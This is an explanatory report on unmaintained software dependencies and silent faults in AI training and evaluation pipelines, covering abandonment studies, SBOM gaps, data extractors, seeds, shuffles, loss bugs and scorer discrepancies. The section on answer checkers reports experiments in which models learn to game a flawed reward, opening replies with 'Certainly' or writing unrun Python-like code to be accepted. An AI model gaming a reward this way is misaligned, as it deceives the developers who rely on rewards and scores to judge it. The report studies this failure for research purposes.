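Panter and Eisty (2026), in *MALTA*, gave maintenance scores to 11,047 packages from Debian, a version of Linux. Recent development counts for 55% of the score, the handling of proposed changes for 35%, and general information, such as popularity and whether the owner has archived the repository, for 10%. Among packages that looked low-risk from their version numbers alone, 62.2% became high-risk under the new score. These reclassified packages had gone an average of 2,019 days, or about five and a half years, without a change to their code.

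Some of these packages may be finished, but the formula can't identify them. A package with no changes in the past 18 months gets zero for development. If nobody proposed a change in that time, the formula also drops the 35% component and rescales the other two, so the package can score at most 0.10/0.65, or about 15 out of 100. A popular package that works perfectly would therefore score almost as low as an abandoned one. In the researchers' test, the score ranked a randomly chosen active project above a declining one about 78% of the time.

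Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, preferred to miss some abandoned packages than to misclassify finished ones. They used two tests:

- **Explicit notice.** The owner archived the repository, added a "no maintenance intended" badge, or wrote near the top of the project's description that maintenance had ended. The date of the notice counts as the date of abandonment.
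- **Activity.** Contributors recorded at least ten actions a year, such as code changes or comments on issues, for two years or more, and then none at all for two years. The date of the last change counts as the date of abandonment.

The activity test detects only projects whose activity stops suddenly. Miller and colleagues tried allowing a few changes a year in the quiet period, but this flagged too many finished packages that still received occasional maintenance. The strict version misses projects whose activity declines slowly and small packages that never had ten actions a year.

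A package can count as abandoned under one test and maintained under another. fastText counts as abandoned under the explicit-notice test because Meta archived it. langdetect doesn't count as abandoned under the activity test, because someone accepted a change to its code years after its last release.

### How many widely used packages are unmaintained?

Miller and colleagues applied their tests to npm for the years 2015 to 2020. From more than a million packages, they selected the 36,164 that reached 10,000 downloads in at least one month. They removed 940 that shared a repository with other packages and 7,124 with very little recorded activity, which left 28,100. Of these, 4,108 (15%) became abandoned during the six years. The abandoned packages had about as many downloads and GitHub stars as the others.

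The 7,124 quiet packages probably include many small utilities like the ones evaluation harnesses use. The overall share of packages without maintainers would be about 12% if all the quiet packages still had maintainers and about 32% if none did. The true figure could also be higher because the activity test needs two years of data both before and after activity stops, so it could only detect packages whose activity stopped in the middle two years of the study.

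To see how users responded, the researchers randomly sampled 60,000 GitHub projects from about two million that had listed one of the abandoned packages at some point. Of these, 2,288 listed the package when its maintenance ended and were still active afterwards. Only 419 of them (18%) had removed it by September 2023, after an average of 13.5 months. For comparison, 17% of projects in a separate sample installed an ordinary update that needed action from them, and 44% in another installed a security patch.

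Projects removed an abandoned package faster if its maintainer had announced the end of maintenance. At any given time, they were 1.58 times as likely to remove such a package as one that had gone quiet without notice (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). The comparison adjusts for differences between the projects, such as age, size and activity, but notices may also come with other help, such as the name of a replacement, which could also speed removal. Many developers of the slower projects may not have known they were using an abandoned package, though keeping one isn't always a mistake.

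These figures cover only direct dependencies. Miller and colleagues estimate that an average of 19 active projects depended directly on each abandoned package, few enough for a departing maintainer to contact. Far more projects use such packages transitively, and their developers usually can't remove a package that another package requires.

Nesbitt's more recent count, from May 2026, covers sixteen package managers. He started with the 8,606 packages that Ecosyste.ms rates as critical based on their downloads and dependents. Their code is in 5,874 repositories, which he sorted into four groups. The PyPI and npm percentages below are based on his counts of 458 and 1,599 repositories.

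| Group | What happened in the past year | All | PyPI | npm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | People changed the code regularly or published a release | 48.8% | 73.1% | 36.1% |
| Dormant | There was little development, but somebody with the power to make changes responded | 20.2% | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| Dead | Reports or proposed changes got no response, or the repository is archived | 12.1% | 8.1% | 11.3% |
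| Unknown | Nobody filed anything and there was no activity | 18.9% | 2.8% | 28.5% |

Nesbitt's 12.1% and Miller and colleagues' 15% measure different things. Nesbitt took a snapshot of repositories across many registries, while Miller and colleagues counted npm packages that became abandoned over six years.

Of the 713 dead repositories, 322 are archived and the other 391 still look open. In 243 of those 391, people proposed changes during the year and nobody accepted any, although some contained the fix for a reported problem. Another weakness is that 1,414 of the dead or dormant packages have exactly one account that can release a new version. In the whole set, 110 security warnings have no fixed version to install.

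The dormant projects may be the more urgent concern because they can still be saved. Nesbitt found 156 dormant repositories where only one maintainer had been active all year. If that person stops, the repository will count as dead as soon as somebody reports a problem.

PyPI's 8.1% is lower than most registries' figures, which is encouraging for AI because most of its software is in Python. But at that rate, a pipeline with 50 packages would include about four with nobody to repair them, and the chance of it including no such packages would be under 2% if packages were abandoned independently of one another. The real number may be higher, since the 8.1% describes the most popular projects on PyPI and a pipeline also contains obscure ones.

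### What studies of machine-learning software have found

Three large studies of dependencies in machine-learning software show which packages AI projects share and how well the projects keep track of them. None counted unmaintained packages, so the general figures from npm and PyPI remain the best available estimates.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) searched the code of 52 open-source language-model projects for import statements and found 482 packages, 94 included with Python and 388 third-party. About 60% of the 482 appeared in only one project, and 11% appeared in more than ten. This suggests that most packages could harm only one project, but the study didn't trace the packages' own dependencies. Parser P would also look unimportant in a study that counted only direct imports.

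The researchers then compared the projects' dependency files with a database of known security flaws. Of the 33 projects with such files, 25 (75.8%) accepted at least one version with a known flaw. Pinning helped only a little, since 19.8% of exact version requirements specified a flawed version and 28.5% of looser ones allowed one. A flawed version isn't necessarily dangerous, because a project may never use the faulty part. Still, only nine of the 52 projects had accepted any change to fix a security problem.

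Security databases reveal little about neglected packages, though. TensorFlow, Django (a toolkit for websites) and Ansible (a tool for managing servers) accounted for 71% of the 890 flaws in the study. All three are large, well-known projects that security researchers examine closely. A small package with no recorded flaws may be sound, or nobody may have checked it. The 3.1% of flaws that remained unfixed tended to be in less popular projects, which fits the idea that small packages get less attention.

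Half the security flaws went undisclosed for more than 56.2 months after they first appeared in a release, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages generally. Even in software that many people use and inspect, a serious mistake can remain for years. Researchers can earn money for reporting security flaws, but nobody pays a comparable reward for finding that a scorer rejects correct answers.

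Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, looked more broadly at the software around language models. They searched PyPI and npm for words such as "LLM", "GPT" and "chatbot" and found 54,393 packages. A language model and human reviewers then removed those that had little to do with language models. The remaining 13,486 packages had 28,704 dependencies between them, and a few packages dominated. The most used was openai, with 1,891 direct dependents and about 2,485 including indirect ones. The data-table package pandas had 1,864 direct dependents, and Hugging Face's transformers had 1,043.

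Following dependencies transitively greatly increased the number of affected packages. One security flaw in transformers affected 16 packages at the first level but 1,336 overall. Across the 180 flaws in the study, the average number of affected packages was 8.3 at the first level, 142.1 at the second and 237.8 at the third. A flaw could reach these packages but would not necessarily harm them.

The researchers also looked for bridges, which are packages with few direct connections that link otherwise separate parts of the graph. For each package, they divided the number of shortest paths running through it by its number of connections. They identified 454 bridges. An early release of language-model-toolkit scored about 43,000 with only two connections. The measure could help find obscure components, but it doesn't show whether anyone uses them, and a bridge that nobody installs poses little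 risk.

The way Hu and colleagues chose packages is a bigger limitation for finding small components. They searched for terms related to language models and excluded general-purpose tools, although pandas remained in the data. Components like word2number, which converts number words to digits, would probably never enter the graph because there is no reason for their descriptions to mention language models.

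An older study by Gao and colleagues shows how a dependency can disappear from the graph while the software still needs it. By November 2021, 364 packages had left the TensorFlow chain and 201 had left the PyTorch chain, because their latest releases no longer listed the framework or anything that needed it. The researchers found reasons for 83 of the TensorFlow departures and 44 of the PyTorch departures. The most common reason for leaving the TensorFlow chain was incompatibility, given for 23 packages. In the PyTorch chain, the reasons included simplifying what the package offered and making the installation smaller, each given for 13 packages.

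Many of the conflicts in the TensorFlow chain arose because Google distributed the framework as three packages that overwrote one another. Some developers responded by deleting TensorFlow from their manifests and telling users to install the right version themselves. Their programs still needed TensorFlow, but a dependency graph no longer showed it.

### What dependency graphs leave out

Code that developers copy into their own projects doesn't appear in a manifest. If the three independent suites in the example had copied P's code instead of installing P, P would have only one direct dependent, H, and the graph would link P to seven suites. A fault in the code would still affect all ten, but a repair to the package would reach only seven. Renamed packages cause a similar problem, since fastText and fasttext-wheel appear in a graph as unrelated packages even though they contain much the same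 code.

Optional dependencies are easy to miss too. lm-eval needs langdetect only for certain tests, so a graph of required packages would not link the two. Tsakpinis and colleagues included optional dependencies, which avoids this gap but counts packages that many users never install.

A manifest may not list the files, including datasets, that a program downloads when it runs. For example, it may list the fastText library but not the classifier that a pipeline downloads for it. Hu and colleagues left datasets and trained models out of their graph, and Liu and colleagues left out most models on Hugging Face because they come without source code to analyse.

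The graph shows hosted services only as the small packages that connect to them. The openai package, which tops Hu and colleagues' list, mainly sends requests to OpenAI's servers and returns the replies. If a scorer uses it to have a model grade answers, the graph shows the package but not the model.

The largest gap is probably private code. AI companies write many of their own data loaders, filters and scorers, and outsiders can't count that code's dependencies or authors. Public studies therefore cover open-source projects better than they cover the most powerful models. A company can build the same graph from its internal code, but outsiders would see the result only if the company published it.

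Researchers can't always test whether the packages they find are maintained. In Gao and colleagues' data, about a third of PyPI packages had no link to their source code, so tests that rely on repository activity can't be used on them. Tsakpinis and colleagues had to omit 26 packages for this reason, although each reached about as many others as the packages on their final list. These cases are few, but a widely used package without a public repository deserves a closer look.

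### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a software product. In May 2021 a US executive order required SBOMs for software that the federal government buys. When somebody finds a flaw in a package, an organisation with good SBOMs can search them to see which of its products are affected. Complete SBOMs for the ten evaluation suites would all include P, so comparing them would reveal the shared parser.

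Many SBOMs are incomplete. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) examined the SBOMs that GitHub automatically generates for 10,000 popular repositories in ten programming languages. None fully met the US government's minimum requirements, because they left out the supplier of each component. More importantly for hidden dependencies, they included transitive dependencies only when the manifest gave a version for the package that brought them in.

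Manifests often don't give an explicit version for a dependency. In the data that *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) assembled, 74.4% of the dependencies had none. An automatically generated SBOM for one of the seven suites that use H could therefore list H but omit P, the component that all ten suites share.

Other tools have similar problems. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested two popular SBOM generators, Syft and Trivy, on JavaScript and Rust projects. Syft found all the Rust dependencies but only 43.78% of the JavaScript ones, while Trivy found 83.85% of the Rust dependencies and 32.71% of the JavaScript ones. Without a lock file, both tools produced an empty SBOM, which a reader could take to mean that the project has no dependencies. The figures don't cover Python, so they don't show how much of an AI pipeline the tools would miss.

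Even a complete SBOM doesn't show whether anyone maintains the components. The US minimum requirements cover each component's supplier, name, version, other identifiers and relationships to other components, as well as who made the list and when. A team has to check separately whether each project is maintained, and check again later, because a maintainer can leave after the list is made.

SPDX, the SBOM standard that GitHub uses, has optional sections for individual files and fragments of code, so a developer could record a copied word list or search pattern there. But GitHub builds its SBOMs from manifests, lock files and dependencies that developers submit, so somebody would have to remember where the copied code came from and add it by hand.

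## How can a faulty component spoil training without an error?

A model learns from whatever text it receives, and the training program doesn't check that text against what the model should have received. A faulty component can remove good pages or admit junk, put examples in a bad order, miscalculate the model's errors, or reward wrong answers, all without stopping the run. The resulting model works but is somewhat worse than it should be, or much worse at one kind of task.

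### Extractors that keep different pages

Filters discard most of what a crawler downloads. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that filtering for RefinedWeb, a large English training set, removed about half of the documents because a language identifier didn't label them as English, and then 24% of the rest for poor quality. These filters score the extracted text rather than the original page, so the choice of extractor affects which pages pass.

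Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same Common Crawl pages through Resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText, then applied DataComp-LM's filters to each version. Of the pages that passed the filters in at least one version, only 39% passed in more than one. Combining all three versions yielded 46% more tokens than Resiliparse alone, or 71% more with looser filters for trafilatura and jusText.

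The models trained on the three versions did about equally well on standard language tests. They differed when the researchers added pages with tables or computer code to the training data and tested the models' handling of tables and code separately. Each column below comes from its own set of training runs, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Extractor | Standard language tests | Questions about tables | Programming |
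|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 42.6 | 11.9 | 25.0 |
| trafilatura | 41.9 | 3.7 | 24.0 |
| jusText | 41.2 | 1.6 | 21.4 |

jusText usually deletes tables and often deletes code, probably because, like the recipe's ingredient list, they contain few very common words. trafilatura keeps more, but it sometimes loses the contents of table cells and the indentation of code. Without the extra code pages, the programming score was 22.5, so adding pages that jusText had processed was worse than adding none. Li and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the larger runs, which makes the small gaps in the table uncertain. The gap on table questions is much too large to dismiss in this way.

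A team that chose its extractor using only the standard tests would conclude that all three were interchangeable. A weakness with tables in DataComp-LM's own 7-billion-parameter model went unnoticed for about two years after DataComp-LM published its work in 2024. The model nearly matched Meta's Llama 3 8B on the standard tests (56.0 against 56.5), but it scored 5.0 on table questions and Llama scored 29.3. The extractor doesn't explain the gap, because the model's training data was extracted with Resiliparse, the best of the three for tables. More pages with tables in the last phase of training raised the score to 22.7.

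### A word list made for a search engine

The code that applied C4's list of blocked words worked as specified. The list had been compiled to keep obscene words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions, where wrongly blocking a word does little harm, but Google used it to delete whole pages.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited C4 two years after Common Crawl had collected the pages. Google had published scripts for recreating it, but running them cost thousands of dollars, so outsiders couldn't easily check the data. Dodge and colleagues built one version with the word list and one without. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but those documents contained 21% of the tokens. The deleted pages were about three times as long as the rest, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

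The researchers sorted a random sample of 100,000 deleted documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. They also used a statistical model to estimate each document's variety of English. The list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so its labels for long web pages are rough, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

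By the time of the audit, Google had trained T5 and the Switch Transformer, two of the largest English models of the period, on C4. Dodge and colleagues expected such models to handle text by and about minorities poorly. They didn't train a model on text that hadn't been filtered with the list to measure the effect, so the damage to the models is inferred from the well-documented loss of data.

C4 also depended on langdetect, the language identifier with one listed maintainer. Google kept only pages that langdetect rated at least 99% likely to be English.

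### Why an accurate identifier can collect the wrong language

A language identifier can be right about almost every page and still produce a dataset that is mostly in the wrong language. Suppose a crawl has a million pages, and 100 of them are in a rare language. The identifier finds all 100, but it also wrongly accepts 0.1% of the others, or about 1,000 pages. Only about 9% of the accepted pages are in the right language.

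*Language ID in the Wild* (2020) gives the general formula:

*precision* = *xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

Precision is the share of accepted pages that are in the target language, *x* is that language's share of the web, *r* is the share of its pages that the identifier finds, and *f* is the share of other pages that it wrongly accepts. In the paper's example, 10,000 of 100 billion pages are in the target language. Even if *f* is 0.01%, the identifier accepts about 10 million wrong pages, and less than 0.1% of the accepted pages are in the target language.

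The problem doesn't show up in ordinary tests because they use similar numbers of examples for each language. If half the test pages were in the rare language, the first example's identifier would have a precision of 99.9%. For English, which makes up a large share of the web, the real precision would be nearly as high, so the same identifier can be fine for one dataset and useless for another. *GlotLID* (2023) reports an average *f* of 0.05% for its own identifier across 1,832 languages. At that rate, about 17% of the accepted pages in the first example would actually be in the rare language.

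Some of the pages wrongly collected for a rare language are in a larger, closely related one. Nigerian Pidgin is especially difficult because so much of the web is in English. Other pages aren't really in any language. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) lists emoji, badly converted PDFs, old fonts that produce the wrong characters, and words with a space between every letter. A model trained on these pages learns this junk as if it were the rare language.

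Developers can filter the accepted pages again with a list of words typical of the language, but somebody who knows the language still has to check the result. For *FineWeb2* (2025), its multilingual dataset, Hugging Face asked native speakers to check 2,000 randomly chosen documents in an audit of Gilaki, Bavarian and Moroccan Arabic. Nobody has done this for most languages, and training on the wrong pages doesn't produce an error.

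### Repeated seeds

Training needs random numbers to set a model's initial weights, shuffle its examples and vary the images it learns from. The same seed always produces the same series of numbers.

Many data loaders divide their work among parallel processes. PyTorch used to start each process as a copy of the main one, including the state of NumPy's random number generator. If a project used NumPy to crop its training images at random, all the processes made the same crops. The model trained on less varied images than its developers intended, and nothing looked wrong unless somebody compared the output of the processes.

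Users had reported the behaviour by 2018. It became widely known in April 2021, when Tanel Pärnamaa warned on Reddit that it affected thousands of open-source projects. *the quest for prng*, a blog post about the episode, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comment that bugs in deep learning "silently make results slightly worse". The post argues that the behaviour is a feature, because users can give each process its own seed. PyTorch now does this automatically. Nobody can measure the total harm, since the effect depended on how much each project relied on random variation.

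Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a more expensive case of a repeated seed. The developers were training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights (adjustable numbers), on 11 trillion tokens. The model was too large for one GPU, so they split each layer's weights between two. The training framework used the same seed on both GPUs, which gave the two halves related starting values when they should have been independent.

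For two days, SmolLM3's training seemed to be going well. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, kept falling, and benchmark scores kept rising. After about a trillion tokens, the developers compared SmolLM3 with saved copies of its predecessor, SmolLM2, from the same stage of training. SmolLM3 was doing worse, although it had nearly twice as many parameters and better data.

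The developers had already tested almost every other change between the two models, so they suspected the code that split the weights. They trained a smaller model with and without splitting, and the split version did worse. They fixed the fault within a day of noticing the gap by adding each GPU's number to the seed, but they had to discard the trillion tokens of training, or roughly 20,000 GPU-hours. They expected that continuing would have produced a model about as good as SmolLM2 that cost almost twice as much to train.

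Earlier small-scale tests of SmolLM3 had missed the fault because they all split the weights too. Their results seemed reasonable, and there was no version without the fault to compare them with.

### Weak shuffles

If similar examples arrive together, the model adjusts to them and then has to readjust when the next group arrives. Developers shuffle the data to prevent this, but a valid shuffle can still leave similar examples close together.

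Just after first launching SmolLM3's training, Hugging Face replaced the data loader because the old one slowed it down. The new loader read each document from beginning to end, so one long, low-quality code file could fill a whole batch. The developers caught the fault early because they noticed that the loss had become noisier and remembered a similar bug from years before. They shuffled the data in advance, which took about an hour, and restarted training.

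The developers of Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs as they happen, found their fault much later. Their model had 32 billion parameters. As Marin explains in its *Marin 32B Retrospective*, the data loader calculated the position of each example with the formula

*p*(*x*) = (*ax* + *b*) mod *N*

where *N* is the number of examples, "mod" means the remainder after division, and *a* and *N* have no common factor. The formula uses every example exactly once and needs almost no memory. With *N* = 10, *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. But with *a* = 1 it is 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which isn't a shuffle at all, and *a* = 9 runs through the list backwards. A very small or very large *a* has the same effect on a large dataset, because neighbouring examples stay close together.

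The fault became visible near step 190,000, about 2,000 steps before the planned end, when the training loss suddenly moved to a new level and stayed there. Such a shift is normal when developers change the mix of data, but these developers had changed nothing. The loss on separate validation data was stable, so the model seemed sound. The developers had already begun to suspect the shuffle. They switched to a Feistel shuffle, which splits each example's number into two halves and mixes them over several rounds, and repeated the last 32,000 steps. The shift disappeared. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) also credits the new shuffle with fixing the problem completely.

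The repeated phase took 1.07 trillion tokens, about a sixth of the final model's training. It also fixed a second failure that had raised no error. A set of mathematics data contained questions from the GSM8K test, and the developers had updated their code to leave them out. But the training run used an old copy of the data stored on the computing cluster. Training on test questions usually raises a model's score, but here it seems to have lowered the score, because the leaked questions were laid out differently from those in EleutherAI's harness. The model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model, which led the developers to the stored copy.

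The average score over 19 tests rose from 63.0 after the first attempt to 65.2 after the second, and the GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1. These gains don't measure the harm from the shuffle, because the developers also replaced the mathematics data and added Python code.

### A wrong denominator

Arithmetic faults can affect a run even if its data is perfect. Developers usually average the loss over a large batch of examples before they adjust the weights, but the batch may not fit in a GPU's memory. Gradient accumulation divides the batch into parts, processes them one at a time and combines the results. The outcome should be the same as processing the whole batch at once.

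Suppose one part of a training batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 3, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 2. The correct average is (300 + 1,800) / 1,000 = 2.1. Until October 2024, several training libraries averaged each part separately and then averaged the results, which gives 2.5. This method counts each token in the short part nine times as much as a token in the long part, so short texts had too much influence on the model.

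Someone had noticed the discrepancy in 2021, but it remained until Benjamin Marie rediscovered it three years later. Unsloth, which develops software for adapting existing models, traced the cause in *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024). The team trained on batches of 16 examples, split into different numbers of parts, and the loss was higher with more parts. Rounding errors were one proposed explanation, but other researchers had seen the same effect with more precise numbers. When the team removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, so the division had to be the cause.

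Unsloth also offers a proof that the faulty method always gives a higher loss, but the proof assumes that every example has the same total loss regardless of length. If the two parts in the example above swapped their average losses, the correct figure would be 2.9 and the faulty one would still be 2.5. The fault could therefore make a run look better or worse than it was.

By 17 October, two days after the post, Unsloth and Hugging Face had worked out a correction for Hugging Face's library. The effect of the three-year delay is hard to estimate. Unsloth found that the faulty method changed the final weights and that its correction reduced the difference more than tenfold, but it didn't report the effect on benchmark scores. The fault also disappears when every part has the same number of tokens. Teams often train new models on sequences of equal length, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo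 3. Those runs probably suffered little, although Unsloth warned that they were affected too. Teams that adapted models to conversations of very different lengths were at greater risk.

The developers of several libraries had made the same mistake, so a team that checked one library against another could have found perfect agreement.

Similar faults still occur. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library now divides the loss by the number of tokens to predict across all the parts. If developers write their own loss function and don't include that number, the library divides by the number of parts instead, so the old mistake can return. In 2026 the developers of DeepSpeed, another widely used training library, corrected a related fault. When a loss combined two passes through a model, the software scaled the contribution of only one of them, according to DeepSpeed's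 *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation*.

### Answer checkers that reward the wrong thing

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives rewards for good answers. For mathematics, the reward often comes from a checker, a program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key. A checker does the same job as a scorer in an evaluation, but its mistakes change the model itself rather than only the measurement of what the model can do.

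A common method has the model write several replies to the same problem and gives each reply an advantage:

*A* = (*reward* − *mean*) / *standard deviation*

The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for that problem. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of four replies are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the correct replies get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Suppose the key gives the answer as an interval, "(3, ∞)", and one of the correct replies writes it as "*x* > 3". If the checker rejects that reply, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The rejected reply gets −0.58, the same as the two wrong ones, and the model learns to avoid correct reasoning. If the checker rejects both correct replies, all four rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

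*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a checking program rejects correct answers. The researchers had a model answer problems from a large mathematics dataset and collected 226,000 replies that Prime Verifier, a widely used program, had marked wrong. Two larger language models checked these replies again, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with only one. The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the model's answer or the answer key, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

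They then trained two models with the same checker. It wrongly rejected about 20% of replies on average, and by the end of training about half the problems had had at least one reply wrongly rejected. The effect was greatest early on, when the checker found no correct reply for 50% of the problems, compared with 35% for the larger models. The researchers had chosen difficult problems, for which a single correct reply is especially valuable. Prime Verifier never raised an error, and the researchers discovered its mistakes only because they had its decisions checked again. When they added a small language model to recheck the rejected answers, training went faster and pass rates rose by up to 10%.

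The direction of a checker's mistakes matters more than their number. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments suggesting that training can tolerate a great deal of random error. One group reported little loss of performance with up to 40% of the verdicts flipped at random, although another found more harm. In theory, a model can still learn as long as the checker is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. With 40% of verdicts flipped, the checker accepts 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so on average the reward still favours correct answers.

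Real checkers make the same mistakes repeatedly, though, and a model can learn to exploit or avoid them. Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always determine the right answer. They then added deliberate faults to the checker:

- **Rejecting correct answers in a common mathematical layout.** The models first stopped using the layout and then learned normally. They ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker, but later.
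- **Accepting answers that were close.** After about 50 steps the checker accepted nearly every reply. The models then had no reason to improve, and their accuracy stopped rising at a lower level.
- **Accepting any reply that contained the word "Certainly".** The models learned to begin with the word. They still did mostly correct arithmetic, but their accuracy also stopped short.
- **Accepting any reply that contained the word "python".** The models began to write Python-like code that nobody ran, followed by an arbitrary number. One reply to the sum above gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Accuracy fell almost to zero.

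Wrong rejections mostly slowed training in these experiments, while wrong acceptances could do permanent damage. The initial error rate didn't predict the result, because a checker that wrongly accepted very few replies at the start could still ruin the model as training made those replies more common. The task was artificial and the "python" rule was deliberately absurd, so the experiments show that this can happen, but not how often. Real checkers also accept wrong answers, for example when a programming problem's tests cover only some of the cases.

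This complicates Xu and colleagues' proposed remedy, a language model that reconsiders rejected answers. It will recover some correct answers but may also accept wrong ones. Egashira and colleagues cite a study in which language-model checkers were more accurate than fixed rules on a set of existing answers but produced worse models after training, because the models being trained learned to exploit the checkers' mistakes. Xu and colleagues' benchmark gains suggest that any such harm didn't outweigh the benefit in their runs. A longer run would give a model more opportunities to find the checker's weaknesses.

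### What loss curves miss

Developers watch the loss throughout a run, and it reveals some faults. Hugging Face's unshuffled documents made it noisy, and Marin's weak shuffle made it jump. But the loss only measures how well a model predicts the text it receives. If an extractor has deleted every table, the model never has to predict one, so the loss doesn't show the omission. Validation data from the same pipeline won't show it either, because the extractor has deleted the tables there too.

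The loss also has no known correct value. SmolLM3's loss fell steadily despite the repeated seed, and its developers could tell that something was wrong only because they had kept copies of an earlier model. A team training its first model would have had no such copies to compare. With gradient accumulation, the faulty code calculated the loss itself, so the loss curve was wrong too. Reinforcement learning can be even more misleading, since developers usually watch the average reward. In the "python" experiment, the reward from the faulty checker could rise while the model forgot how to add.

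Large-scale training tolerates many faults. Marin's developers repeated only the last phase, so more than 5 trillion tokens of the final model's training still used the weak shuffle. The model nevertheless scored 65.2 on average, compared with 63.2 for OLMo 2 32B, previously the best model of its kind with fully public data and code. Random mistakes in different directions tend to cancel out over billions of examples, but a larger run just repeats a consistent mistake more often. If an extractor deletes tables, for example, using it on ten times as many pages won't add any tables to the training data.

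Most of the people who corrected these faults worked on active projects, and they often needed only days once they had found the cause. The delay came earlier, when nobody knew there was anything to fix. Publishing a repair takes longer when the component is unmaintained. Even a prompt repair doesn't change a model already trained, so developers have to decide whether the improvement is worth the cost of retraining it.

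## How much can a faulty component change a test score?

A fault in an evaluation can change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points, even though the model itself is unchanged. Most differences are only a few points, which is still enough to reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores. Researchers who have kept a model's replies can measure a scorer's effect exactly by rescoring the same replies with a different scorer.

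### LLaMA's three MMLU scores

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the programs that ran the test. Meta had adapted code from the test's creators at UC Berkeley, while the leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness. Hugging Face ran both programs, and a third from Stanford's HELM, on eight models.

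The prompts differed slightly, but the main difference was how each program worked out which option the model had chosen:

- The Berkeley program compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. A model could get the mark even if it would rather have written some other word.
- HELM had the model write a reply and marked anything except the right letter wrong.
- EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together.

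When a program compares complete answers, it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in each answer, so length affects the result. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, while two tokens with 0.7 each give 0.49. The program picks the shorter answer, although the model gave each of its tokens a lower probability. Whoever writes the program must also choose whether to correct for length by averaging over the tokens.

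| Model | Berkeley | HELM | EleutherAI, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The Berkeley and HELM scores differed by at most 2.4 points for each of the eight models. With EleutherAI's program, LLaMA 65B scored about 15 points lower and fell behind Falcon 40B, which it beat easily with the other two. GPT-NeoX 20B, which had scored about as well as guessing, gained 7 points. An engineer who had reproduced LLaMA 65B perfectly and tested it with EleutherAI's program would have concluded that the training had gone wrong.

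All three methods are reasonable ways to run a multiple-choice test, but publishing their results under one name caused problems. Contributors to EleutherAI's harness changed its method to match Berkeley's, and Hugging Face began retesting every model on the leaderboard.

Harnesses still handle MMLU differently. *Rollout Cards* (2026) compares what they do when a prompt is too long for the model. EleutherAI's harness cuts the prompt and records the result as complete. Hugging Face's lighteval gives a warning but doesn't count the prompts it cuts. A model can therefore fail a question because it received only part of the prompt, and the final score won't show this.

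### How a mathematics scorer reads an answer

A mathematics scorer finds the answer in the model's reply, converts it to a symbolic form that a program can calculate with, and compares it with the reference answer. An error at any step can make the scorer mark a correct answer wrong.

The leaderboard's mathematics test, MATH-Hard, consisted of 1,324 difficult problems. The prompt included five solved examples, each of which gave its result in the sentence "Final answer is", followed by the answer and "I hope it is correct." The scorer searched the reply for this sentence, used SymPy to convert the answer, and compared the two expressions. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists answers that this scorer handled wrongly, including these:

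| Step | What the model wrote | What the old scorer made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer | 7/9, in an ordinary closing sentence | No answer |
| Find the answer | 5, in a box, followed by "cars" | No answer |
| Convert it | 2*x* + 4*y* + *z* − 19 = 0 | 0 |
| Convert it | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | No answer |
| Convert it | 100% | No answer |
| Compare it | 0.333333, where the reference was 1/3 | Not equal |
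| Compare it | *k* = 1, where the reference was 1 | Not equal |

In nearly all these mistakes, the scorer rejected a correct answer. Its mistake on the equation is more worrying because it extracted a definite but wrong value. If it read the reference equation the same way, it would also have accepted any other equation with zero on the right-hand side.

Scorers that follow fixed rules generally err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three of them on a dataset with many kinds of answers. Of the answers they accepted, 98% to 100% were correct, but they accepted only 35% to 58% of all correct answers. Repairing such a scorer therefore usually raises test scores.

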